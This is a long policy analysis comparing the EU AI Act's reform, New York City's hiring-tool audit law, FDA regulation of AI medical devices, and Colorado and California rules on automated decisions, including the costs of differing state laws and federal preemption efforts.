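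In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the reform mostly postponed the deadline and that the Act's main problems lie in its design. Standards meant for every sector, she writes, may work in one and be almost meaningless in another, and few outside inspection bodies are qualified to assess a product under all the laws that apply to it. A company waiting for a missing standard in 2026 could still lack it when the new deadline arrives.

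Her criticism fits medical devices well. The Omnibus lets bodies that already inspect devices assess AI too if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This simplifies the procedure but does not add inspectors. Her criticism fits machinery less well, because the Omnibus changed which law applies, not only when it takes effect. But machine makers cannot know their new AI duties until the Commission writes the delegated acts.

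The delay also affects products long after 2028. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties. A model of X-ray software that first goes on sale in July 2028 could avoid duties that apply to a rival launched that September, until its maker significantly changes the design. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to rush products onto the market before the deadline. It might also discourage changes that would improve a product but bring it under the new rules.

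### What the delegated acts have to settle

The argument for a single procedure is strongest where the same evidence satisfies both laws. A manufacturer gains nothing by describing one quality system in two formats, and an inspector who knows robots is better placed to judge a robot's camera. But the laws overlap only partly in both sectors, and the parts that do not overlap include some of the main reasons for the AI Act. Legislators could remove the duplicated work by either route, provided they kept the duties on training data and human oversight.

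The routes differ in what happens if the Commission is late or writes weak rules. A medical-device maker must meet all of the Act's duties from August 2028 unless the Commission has limited some of them, so delay would leave it with too many duties. A machine maker will have no equivalent duties unless the Commission has added them to machinery law, so delay would leave workers near machines with too little protection, although that law's general safety requirements will apply.

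Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act but cannot amend it. For machinery, they have two months to object, and either can extend this by two more. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they typically need twelve months to comply with a single standard. To give machine makers that long after the objection period, the Commission would have to adopt the machinery rules by June 2027, or by April if the period is extended. The Omnibus sets a date by which the rules must apply, but no date for adopting them. Device makers, who lost the argument in May, are due to learn by August 2027 which duties they can drop, and may know their final obligations before machine makers do.

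The wording of the requirements will matter more than which section lists each product. If the machinery rules require a manufacturer to show that its camera recognises people in the postures and clothing seen in real factories, the move will preserve the Act's protection under a simpler procedure. A general instruction to consider AI risks would not. For medical devices, the Commission could accept one quality system for both laws and still require the skin-cancer tool's maker to check its data for bias. If the Commission instead treats good average results as equivalent protection, the tool could pass while missing 40 percent of melanomas on dark skin.

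## Whether narrow rules work: hiring tools in New York and medical AI in the United States

European makers of medical devices want a single regulator for AI devices and no general AI law on top, as their American competitors already have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices since 1976. New York City's narrow rule is much newer and covers only software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Supporters expect narrow rules to fit each use better, and regulators who know a field to enforce them better. Both regimes now have a record to check those expectations against.

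### A law for hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) summarises the law in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received the required notices.

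The auditor must be independent of the employer and the software company. The notice must tell candidates that the employer will use a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

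The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The department's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion that somebody reached by other means. Suppose a New York supermarket buys software that ranks job applicants. The law applies if the manager gives the ranking more weight than anything else, but not if she says the interview counts for more, even though the software and the applicants are the same.

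### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the supermarket's software advances 400 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 40 and 60 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. For software that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability.

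This measure is much easier to calculate than the sensitivity that Park proposes for hiring, because it requires only the numbers of people who applied and advanced. But a reader cannot tell from a ratio of 0.67 whether the software turned away good candidates or whether the two groups differed in experience.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 justifies a closer look, but the supermarket could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. Illinois has a more direct rule, which since January 2026 has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

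New York's rules also let employers that use the same software combine their data. If a small employer advances 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60. If a large employer advances 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men, the two together advance 48 percent of women and 50 percent of men, a ratio of 0.96. A woman applying to the small employer could not tell from the combined audit that it advances women much less often than men.

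### What 155 students found

The best evidence on the law's first months comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), a study involving researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. They trained 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

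The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The results are therefore more informative about professional jobs than about supermarket jobs. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

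An employer without a published audit may be ignoring the law, but it may also not use such software, give it too little weight for the law to apply, or have sent its notices by email. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The study therefore does not show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking it.

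It is unclear how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. The 14 audits would mean that 70 percent had complied if 20 employers used such tools, but only 7 percent if 200 did. Even the count of 14 is uncertain, since one employer published an audit while stating that the law did not apply to its software. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

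The published audits also do not give a reliable picture of hiring software. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they contained were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers withhold low ratios because publishing them would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fine.

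The audits also omitted a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2 percent of the data. The city allows this because small samples give erratic results. But most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups, so little is still known about how the tools treat them.

The law had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though nobody knows whether its human recruiters were fairer. To make it easier to interpret cases where an employer posts no audit, the researchers recommend that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer says it gives the result. They would also require employers to put their audits in one public database. Both changes would leave the law as narrow as it is now.

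### Who was enforcing it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), partly because it was hard to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

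The larger problem is that rejected applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to software, and better call routing would not have solved it. Complaints work better for unpaid wages, because workers know what they earned.

The department had also looked at 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data used and where employers had posted the results. Nobody has established how many of these were real violations. As Timko and Schmidt note, all 32 companies had already published audits, so the review could not find an employer that had ignored the law.

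Sources disagree about whether the department could have searched for such employers. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. If the Comptroller is right, the department needs only staff and a decision to use them; otherwise, the council has to amend the law.

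The department had few staff to spare for enforcing the law. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then head told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. Her statement weakens the usual argument for narrow rules more than any of the Comptroller's numbers do, because that argument assumes that the regulator already knows the field. New York gave a rule about hiring discrimination to an agency that mainly handled consumer protection, wages and business licences, although the city also has a human rights commission.

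### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which was a weak reason because it had done little to look for any.

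The department has more money and a more aggressive leader in 2026. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. He told the council in May that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He listed settlements with delivery apps and fast-food franchises, and action against a car dealer, but no case about hiring software.

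Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* in October. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) counts algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. A new research division should make it easier to investigate them. In August, though, Cunningham and Witt still wrote that stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would follow if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

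In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an office of AI oversight inside the department. The office would run a complaint portal and recommend cases, but could not impose penalties itself. It would cover housing, credit and city services as well as hiring. One proposed remedy for a narrow rule's weak enforcement is therefore a broader office, where people could complain about AI without knowing which law applied.

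### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA has the expertise and powers that New York's department lacked. It sorts devices into three classes by risk and can keep a device off the market until its reviewers have seen evidence about it.

Most AI devices enter the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks possible brain bleeds on scans. It would choose an earlier bleed detector as its predicate, show that both have the same intended use, and provide test results to show that any technical differences do not make the new one less safe or effective. The company usually does not have to run a clinical trial.

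Clearance is quick and lets reviewers build on earlier decisions, but small declines in accuracy can accumulate from one device to the next. If the original detector finds 95 percent of bleeds and each of five successors finds two percentage points less than its predicate, the last finds 85 percent. Reviewers can object to such a decline, but the legal comparison is with the predicate, not the first device in the chain. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains and found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied descended from devices without AI.

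The FDA uses a different procedure, called De Novo, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. In 2018 it used this procedure to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a specialist interpreting them. Its developers tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and set the pass marks beforehand, at 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. It achieved about 87 and 91 percent. When the FDA authorises a device through De Novo, it also sets requirements that later devices of the same type must meet.

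This is the strongest example of what a narrow rule can do. The pass marks applied to one disease and one kind of patient, and the regulator saw the results before any clinic could buy the product. A law that also covered credit scoring could not include such specific numbers. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, a stricter procedure in which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

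### How good the evidence is

The FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Few of their manufacturers published evidence as good as the evidence for IDx-DR.

Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 126 described only retrospective studies, which test the software on old records instead of following new patients. Ninety-three did not report an evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned how the device performed in different demographic groups.

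Testing medical AI at only one hospital can miss poor performance elsewhere, because hospitals differ in their scanners and patients. Wu and colleagues trained their own software to find collapsed lungs on X-rays, and it did worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied its training images.

Many of the tests were also small. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 30 of 300 patients have the disease and the software finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 74 and 97 percent. A separate result for patients with dark skin might be based on three or four cases.

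These figures cover only what the FDA published. A manufacturer may have submitted results for each group that do not appear in the summary. Hospitals deciding what to buy, like New York's job seekers, therefore cannot tell whether a test was never done or just never published. The difference is that an FDA reviewer can demand the full results.

### Recalls

Recalls give some indication of what reviewers missed. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with its recall records. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, about 6 percent of the total. The most common cause, in 109 events, was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

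Hospitals can sometimes keep using a recalled device. For software, a recall often means that the manufacturer sends out a correction. The 182 recalls involved sixty devices, an average of about three each, so a few troublesome products account for much of the total.

The early timing suggests that better testing before authorisation would have caught some of the faults, and recalled devices were more likely to lack reported clinical validation. But the 43 percent partly reflects how young the market is. Any recall of a device that has been on sale for only a year is an early one, so when many devices are new, recalls will seem to come early. A fairer measure would follow all the devices authorised in one year for the same length of time.

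Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch devices too soon. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell to more hospitals, where more doctors can notice a fault. A device that nobody has recalled may be reliable, but it may also have few users or make mistakes that are hard to see, as the skin-cancer tool did on dark skin.

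### Approving changes in advance

A conventional device stays much the same after clearance, but developers can keep improving AI software by training it on new data. Requiring a new clearance for every significant change would give manufacturers a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed, but if no change needed one, the software in use would soon differ from the version the FDA had reviewed.

Congress gave the agency a way around this in December 2022, when it authorised predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and the FDA approves both together. The plan has three parts:

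- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making and testing them, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The maker of the bleed detector might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The maker would commit to testing each version on 1,000 scans not used for training, and to releasing the version only if it found at least 92 percent of bleeds without raising more false alarms than before. The maker could then release an improved version without another submission. It could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would change the device's intended use.

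Such a plan lets a specialist test the changes that some AI systems undergo after sale, which the European Commission gave as one reason for a general AI law. That general law, the EU's AI Act, also lets the provider of a system that keeps learning describe changes in advance, and those changes do not require a new conformity assessment. The FDA adds a reviewer with the expertise to judge whether 92 percent is good enough for detecting a brain bleed.

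A small minority of listed devices have a change plan. Many reached the market before Congress created the option, and manufacturers can use it only if they can predict how their software will change. Until more devices with plans have been on sale for several years, nobody can say whether the plans make updates safer or only faster.

### Software the FDA did not review

Some of the most widely used medical AI never went through any of these procedures. Epic, which supplies patient records systems to American hospitals, offered them a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without FDA clearance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18 percent of all stays. Epic disputed the findings.

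In 2016 Congress decided that some software that advises doctors is not a medical device, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA said in 2022 that software predicting a time-critical condition such as sepsis normally does not qualify for this exclusion, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company. Hospitals therefore chose between sepsis products for years without assurance that the FDA had reviewed them.

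Like the gap in New York's law, the exclusion depends on how much a person relies on the software, which is hard for an outsider to observe and easy for a company to describe in its own favour. Health chatbots fall outside device law for a related reason, since whether the law covers them depends on the purpose their makers state.

An agency can also lose its expertise quickly. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed FDA staff who reviewed medical devices, including specialists in AI, and within days asked some of them to return.

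### Would a general law have done better?

These studies document failures of scope, evidence and enforcement. A general law can fail in all of these ways, and none of the studies compares a narrow rule with a general law. The table compares the two American regimes with the AI Act's rules for hiring tools, which do not apply until December 2027.

| Question | Local Law 144 | FDA clearance | AI Act, for hiring tools |
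|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the rule applies? | The employer | The manufacturer | The provider |
| Who tests the product? | An auditor whom the employer pays | The manufacturer | The provider |
| What result is good enough? | Any result | One comparable to the predicate's | An "appropriate" one |
| Does a public body review it before use? | No | Yes | No |
| What can outsiders see? | A summary on the employer's website | A summary from the FDA | An entry in an EU database |

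The AI Act would avoid one of New York's problems, because it treats software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics as high-risk however little weight managers give the ranking. The Act's duties also fall mainly on the company that built the software, whereas New York placed them on employers, who often cannot inspect it. New York could copy the wider definition without adopting a general law, but it would find it harder to impose duties on developers, since a city has limited power over software companies based elsewhere.

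The comparison with the FDA favours the narrow regulator's rules as written, because FDA reviewers see test results before a product is sold, while the provider of a European hiring tool assesses itself. Narrowness alone does not explain this difference, since Local Law 144 is narrower than device law and has been enforced far less. The FDA had decades of experience, specialist staff and the power to refuse a product. A legislature could give a general regulator the same staff and power.

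Europe's new rules will make a real comparison possible. Many companies sell the same diagnostic software in Europe and America, and from August 2028 the AI Act's duties will apply to it only in Europe. Researchers could estimate the Act's effect on serious recalls as

effect = (*E*<sub>after</sub> − *E*<sub>before</sub>) − (*A*<sub>after</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>),

where *E* and *A* are the yearly recalls per 1,000 devices in Europe and America. If European recalls fell from 20 to 12 while American ones fell from 20 to 17, the estimated effect would be five fewer recalls per 1,000 devices. Researchers would have to leave out older models that the Act exempts, and to check that the Act had not simply made companies report more faults. They would also underestimate its benefit if manufacturers improved the software for European inspectors and then sold the better version in America.

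## What it costs when rules differ: the American states and Washington

A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with software must publish a bias audit in New York City and avoid discriminatory effects in Illinois. From 1 January 2027 it may also have to follow new rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California. Business groups call this a patchwork, and both they and the White House want to replace it with one national standard. Its cost depends partly on the number of laws, but much more on whether one product can satisfy all of them.

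### Four relations between rules

Two states' rules on the same matter can be:

- Identical: both states impose the same duty and accept the same proof of compliance.
- Duplicative: both impose the same duty, but each wants its own paperwork.
- Nested: one state's duty is a stricter version of the other's, so a product that meets the stricter one meets both.
- Conflicting: no single version of the product can comply in both states.

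Suppose a company spends 100 to build a product to a standard and 10 to file proof that it complies. Its total cost is

cost = 100 × builds + 10 × filings.

The table applies this to a company that sells in five states.

| Relation between the five states' rules | Builds | Filings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with one filing accepted by all | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| Duplicative | 1 | 5 | 150 |
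| Nested | 1 | 5 | 150 |
| Conflicting | 5 | 5 | 550 |

The units are invented, and the total in the nested row may be a little low because a system that meets the strictest standard may cost more to build. If that build cost 140, the total would be 190, still about a third of the cost of five separate builds. Persuading the states to accept one filing would save the company 40, while replacing conflicting rules with nested ones would save it 400.

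State requirements to report incidents with frontier models are an example of nested rules, because a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline also meets California's. Two states' rules would conflict if one required employers to ask applicants their race, to test for bias, and the other prohibited the question. A count of state laws does not distinguish nested rules from conflicting ones.

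### Colorado's first law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general AI law. Its sponsor borrowed heavily from a Connecticut bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Like the EU's AI Act, the law applied its main duties only to high-risk systems, defined as those that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or medical care.

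Colorado's AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's effects every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis criticised the law's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. He soon formed a working group to revise it.

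Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* argues that an employer could not tell how much AI had to contribute to a decision before Colorado's law applied. Software that only removed incomplete job applications might have been covered. The foundation, which favours free markets, also objected that companies could break the law if their systems produced unequal results, even without any intent to discriminate. The US Supreme Court has allowed claims based on unequal effects in hiring since 1971, so this kind of liability was not new for employers.

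Legislators tried to amend the law in 2025, first in their regular session and then in a special one. They could not agree on what to change, so they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint two weeks later. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had joined a case against a state AI law. The department argued that the law's disclosure duties violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and that its duty to prevent discrimination violated the right to equal protection because it would make developers take race and sex into account.

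To see the force of the second argument, suppose a developer learns that its software advances women at two-thirds the rate of men. If the developer adjusts the software to narrow the gap, it has arguably made a decision based on sex. Colorado could have replied that a developer can often fix the cause, such as a misleading criterion, without treating any applicant differently because of sex.

xAI and Colorado's attorney general reached an agreement before any judge had to choose between these arguments, and a magistrate judge approved it on 27 April. The state would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the state from applying the law. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes this as a court blocking enforcement, but the state had consented and the judge did not decide whether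 the law was constitutional.

Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, and does not use the term "high-risk".

| Matter | 2024 law, which never took effect | 2026 law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
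| Assessing risks | Deployers run a risk programme and assess effects yearly | No such duty |
| What developers tell deployers | Intended uses, training data, evaluation methods and steps taken against bias | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limits and instructions |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Not required, but companies keep records for three years |
| Notice to the public | Whenever people interact with AI, and before consequential decisions | Before a covered tool influences a consequential decision |
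| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review where commercially reasonable |

Colorado carried human review over from its 2024 law, which already required an appeal to a person where technically feasible. McDermott is right about this, whereas Levi and Ghaemmaghami present human review as an addition.

Under the new law, a woman the supermarket rejects will be able to ask a manager to reconsider, but neither of them can tell from her application alone that the software advances women less often than men. The 2024 law would have required the supermarket to check for such a pattern every year. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects to the loss of these safety and testing requirements.

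The new law also leaves more to sector rules. It largely exempts health organisations that federal privacy law covers and medical devices that the FDA regulates, and it treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's own law on algorithms. Lenders can adapt the notices they already send under federal credit law. These provisions prevent some duplication, though EPIC complains that they exempt many of the organisations most likely to use such tools.

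### What Colorado still has to decide

Attorney general Phil Weiser must finish the detailed rules by 1 January, the day the law takes effect. His department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The hardest question was when software "materially influences" a decision. The draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker reviewed the software's output and the decision matched it.

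Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. He has a point. Suppose a manager and a tool each judge 90 percent of applicants correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

of cases even if the manager ignores the tool. The draft lets the employer rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information. Without any presumption, Colorado would risk repeating New York City's experience, where employers could avoid the hiring law by saying that something else mattered more.

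The Chamber also wants companies' duties to begin at least a year after the rules are final. Weiser's department has promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and that promise is not binding. Consumer advocates want stricter rules. EPIC and two other groups told the department that deployers could use several of the draft rules to avoid responsibility.

Colorado may have to wait to enforce the new law even after its rules are final, because the April agreement also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The length of the wait depends on xAI's deadline for requesting an injunction, and two law firms read the order differently. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from the new law. McDermott counts from the final adoption of rules, which would let xAI file as late as January 2027 and could delay enforcement for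 months.

The new law removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, so a court may find some or all of xAI's claims moot. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still left open whether the federal campaign would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

### One decision under two states' rules

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules on automated decisions with Colorado's, which start on the same day. California regulates a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement. Its rules do not apply if the supermarket's manager understands the software's ranking, reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to reject it. Colorado's rules can still apply, because a tool that only assists her may affect the outcome.

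California also leaves out many smaller companies. Its rules apply to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

Where both sets of rules apply, California generally requires more before the decision, while Colorado requires more on some points afterwards. A business in California must explain in advance how the tool works and what alternatives people have. Colorado requires only a prominent public notice beforehand, but rejected applicants must later receive an explanation and can correct false data about themselves. California has different rules on access to information, and its automated-decision rules contain no separate right of correction.

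Neither state's rules are stricter overall, but a company can often follow the stricter version of each duty. Suppose it costs 100 to build a system for California and another 20 to add Colorado's explanations and corrections. Paperwork adds 10 for each state, so one system for both costs 140, compared with 220 for two separate systems. The rules therefore look closer to nested than conflicting, although the combined system costs more than a system for either state alone.

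Rules can also overlap within one state. Colorado's privacy law already lets people opt out of some automated profiling, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the new law does not explain how the two sets of rights fit together.

### What Washington has tried

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) explains that an executive order cannot by itself invalidate a state statute, although it can discourage states from passing one.

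President Trump signed such an order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. Trump also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

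On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, which asserts that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal singled out the Colorado law that legislators had repealed in May, so it was already out of date when it appeared.

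Companies have had little success in court so far. In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue. The decision left largely unresolved whether the ban restricts free speech, and xAI has appealed.

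### The case for one national standard

The White House argues that a national standard would help American companies compete with China. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) adds that differing rules hurt startups more than large companies, which already have compliance departments. A fixed cost also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If each unit in the earlier example is $1,000, five conflicting rules cost $550,000. That is more than a quarter of annual revenue for a startup with $2 million in sales, but under 0.03 percent for a company with $2 billion. States can reduce this burden by exempting small companies, as California does.

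Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber of Commerce, argue that the most restrictive states effectively bind every company that operates nationwide. But if complying with the strictest state's rules were enough everywhere, a company would need only one version of its product. Their argument is stronger as a point about self-government, since Texans may have to use products designed for rules that Californians chose.

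The Chamber's best-known estimate is that Colorado's 2024 law, applied nationwide, could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less economic output by 2030. It extends a study of Colorado by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group that usually favours lower taxes and lighter regulation. The institute assumed that production costs would rise by 1 percent in six industries, including finance and healthcare, and used an economic model to estimate a loss of about 40,000 jobs. It could not measure what companies spent on complying because the law had not taken effect.

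The two estimates imply different losses of output per job, which is another reason for caution. Crenshaw and Richards put Colorado's loss of output at $7 billion, or $175,000 for each lost job, but their national figures imply only about $75,000. Both calculations use the same type of model and concern the same law, and the article does not explain the difference.

Other groups have repeated or extended these numbers. An opinion article in the Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), warns of 30,000 lost jobs, which matches the institute's upper estimate for the technology sector. The James Madison Institute in Florida calculated that similar rules would cost that state's economy $38 billion. Florida produces about 6 percent of American output, so at the same rate the national loss would be over $600 billion, more than ten times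 the Chamber's figure. The two estimates may cover different periods, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

California's official assessment used a more transparent method, multiplying hours of work by wages and by the number of businesses affected. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, sets out the calculation for the draft rules. A risk assessment would take 120 hours at a blended wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business in the first year. California had 52,326 businesses under its privacy law. The total would be $89 million if a quarter of them needed an assessment and $354 million if all of them did. The economists averaged three such scenarios to reach $207 million.

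The whole package came to about $3.4 billion in its first year, but the largest part had little to do with AI:

| Part of California's draft rules | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

Crenshaw and Richards cite a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for small Californian businesses, but that total includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements. Rules on automated decisions account for about a quarter of it. They worry about a coffee shop that wants to expand into other states, but California's thresholds would exempt most coffee shops.

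Rinehart thinks official estimates are probably too low, partly because small companies would have to hire outside specialists at higher rates. The rules on automated decisions could cost $18 billion to $210 billion over ten years, depending on his assumptions. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the work as if they were compliance officers, and most of their answers were higher than the official ones. These estimates are guesses about hours, and nobody has checked them against companies' records.

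None of these figures measures the cost of a patchwork. The Chamber's estimate, for example, imagines the same law in every state, which would make the rules identical. If Congress passed that law, companies would have much the same expense. To isolate the effect of differences, an economist would have to calculate

cost of differences = cost under varying rules − cost under one equally strict rule.

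In the earlier example, the figure is 40 for nested rules and 440 for conflicting ones. Nobody has published such an estimate for American AI laws. An app developers' association that opposes the patchwork of state laws conceded to S&P Global that the "full economic impact remains uncertain".

### The case for state laws

States and consumer groups mostly object to removing state laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to EPIC, forty attorneys general opposed it, including Colorado's, though Polis supported it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. When the White House published its own framework in March 2026, EPIC called it "light on protection". If a federal law cancelled Colorado's right to an explanation without replacing it, rejected applicants would lose that right,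 and the savings would go to companies they may never deal with.

Supporters of state laws also defend them as experiments. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Critics reply that state AI laws do carry that risk, because a developer may change a product everywhere to satisfy one state. Such a change spreads both the benefits and the drawbacks of that state's rule to the others.

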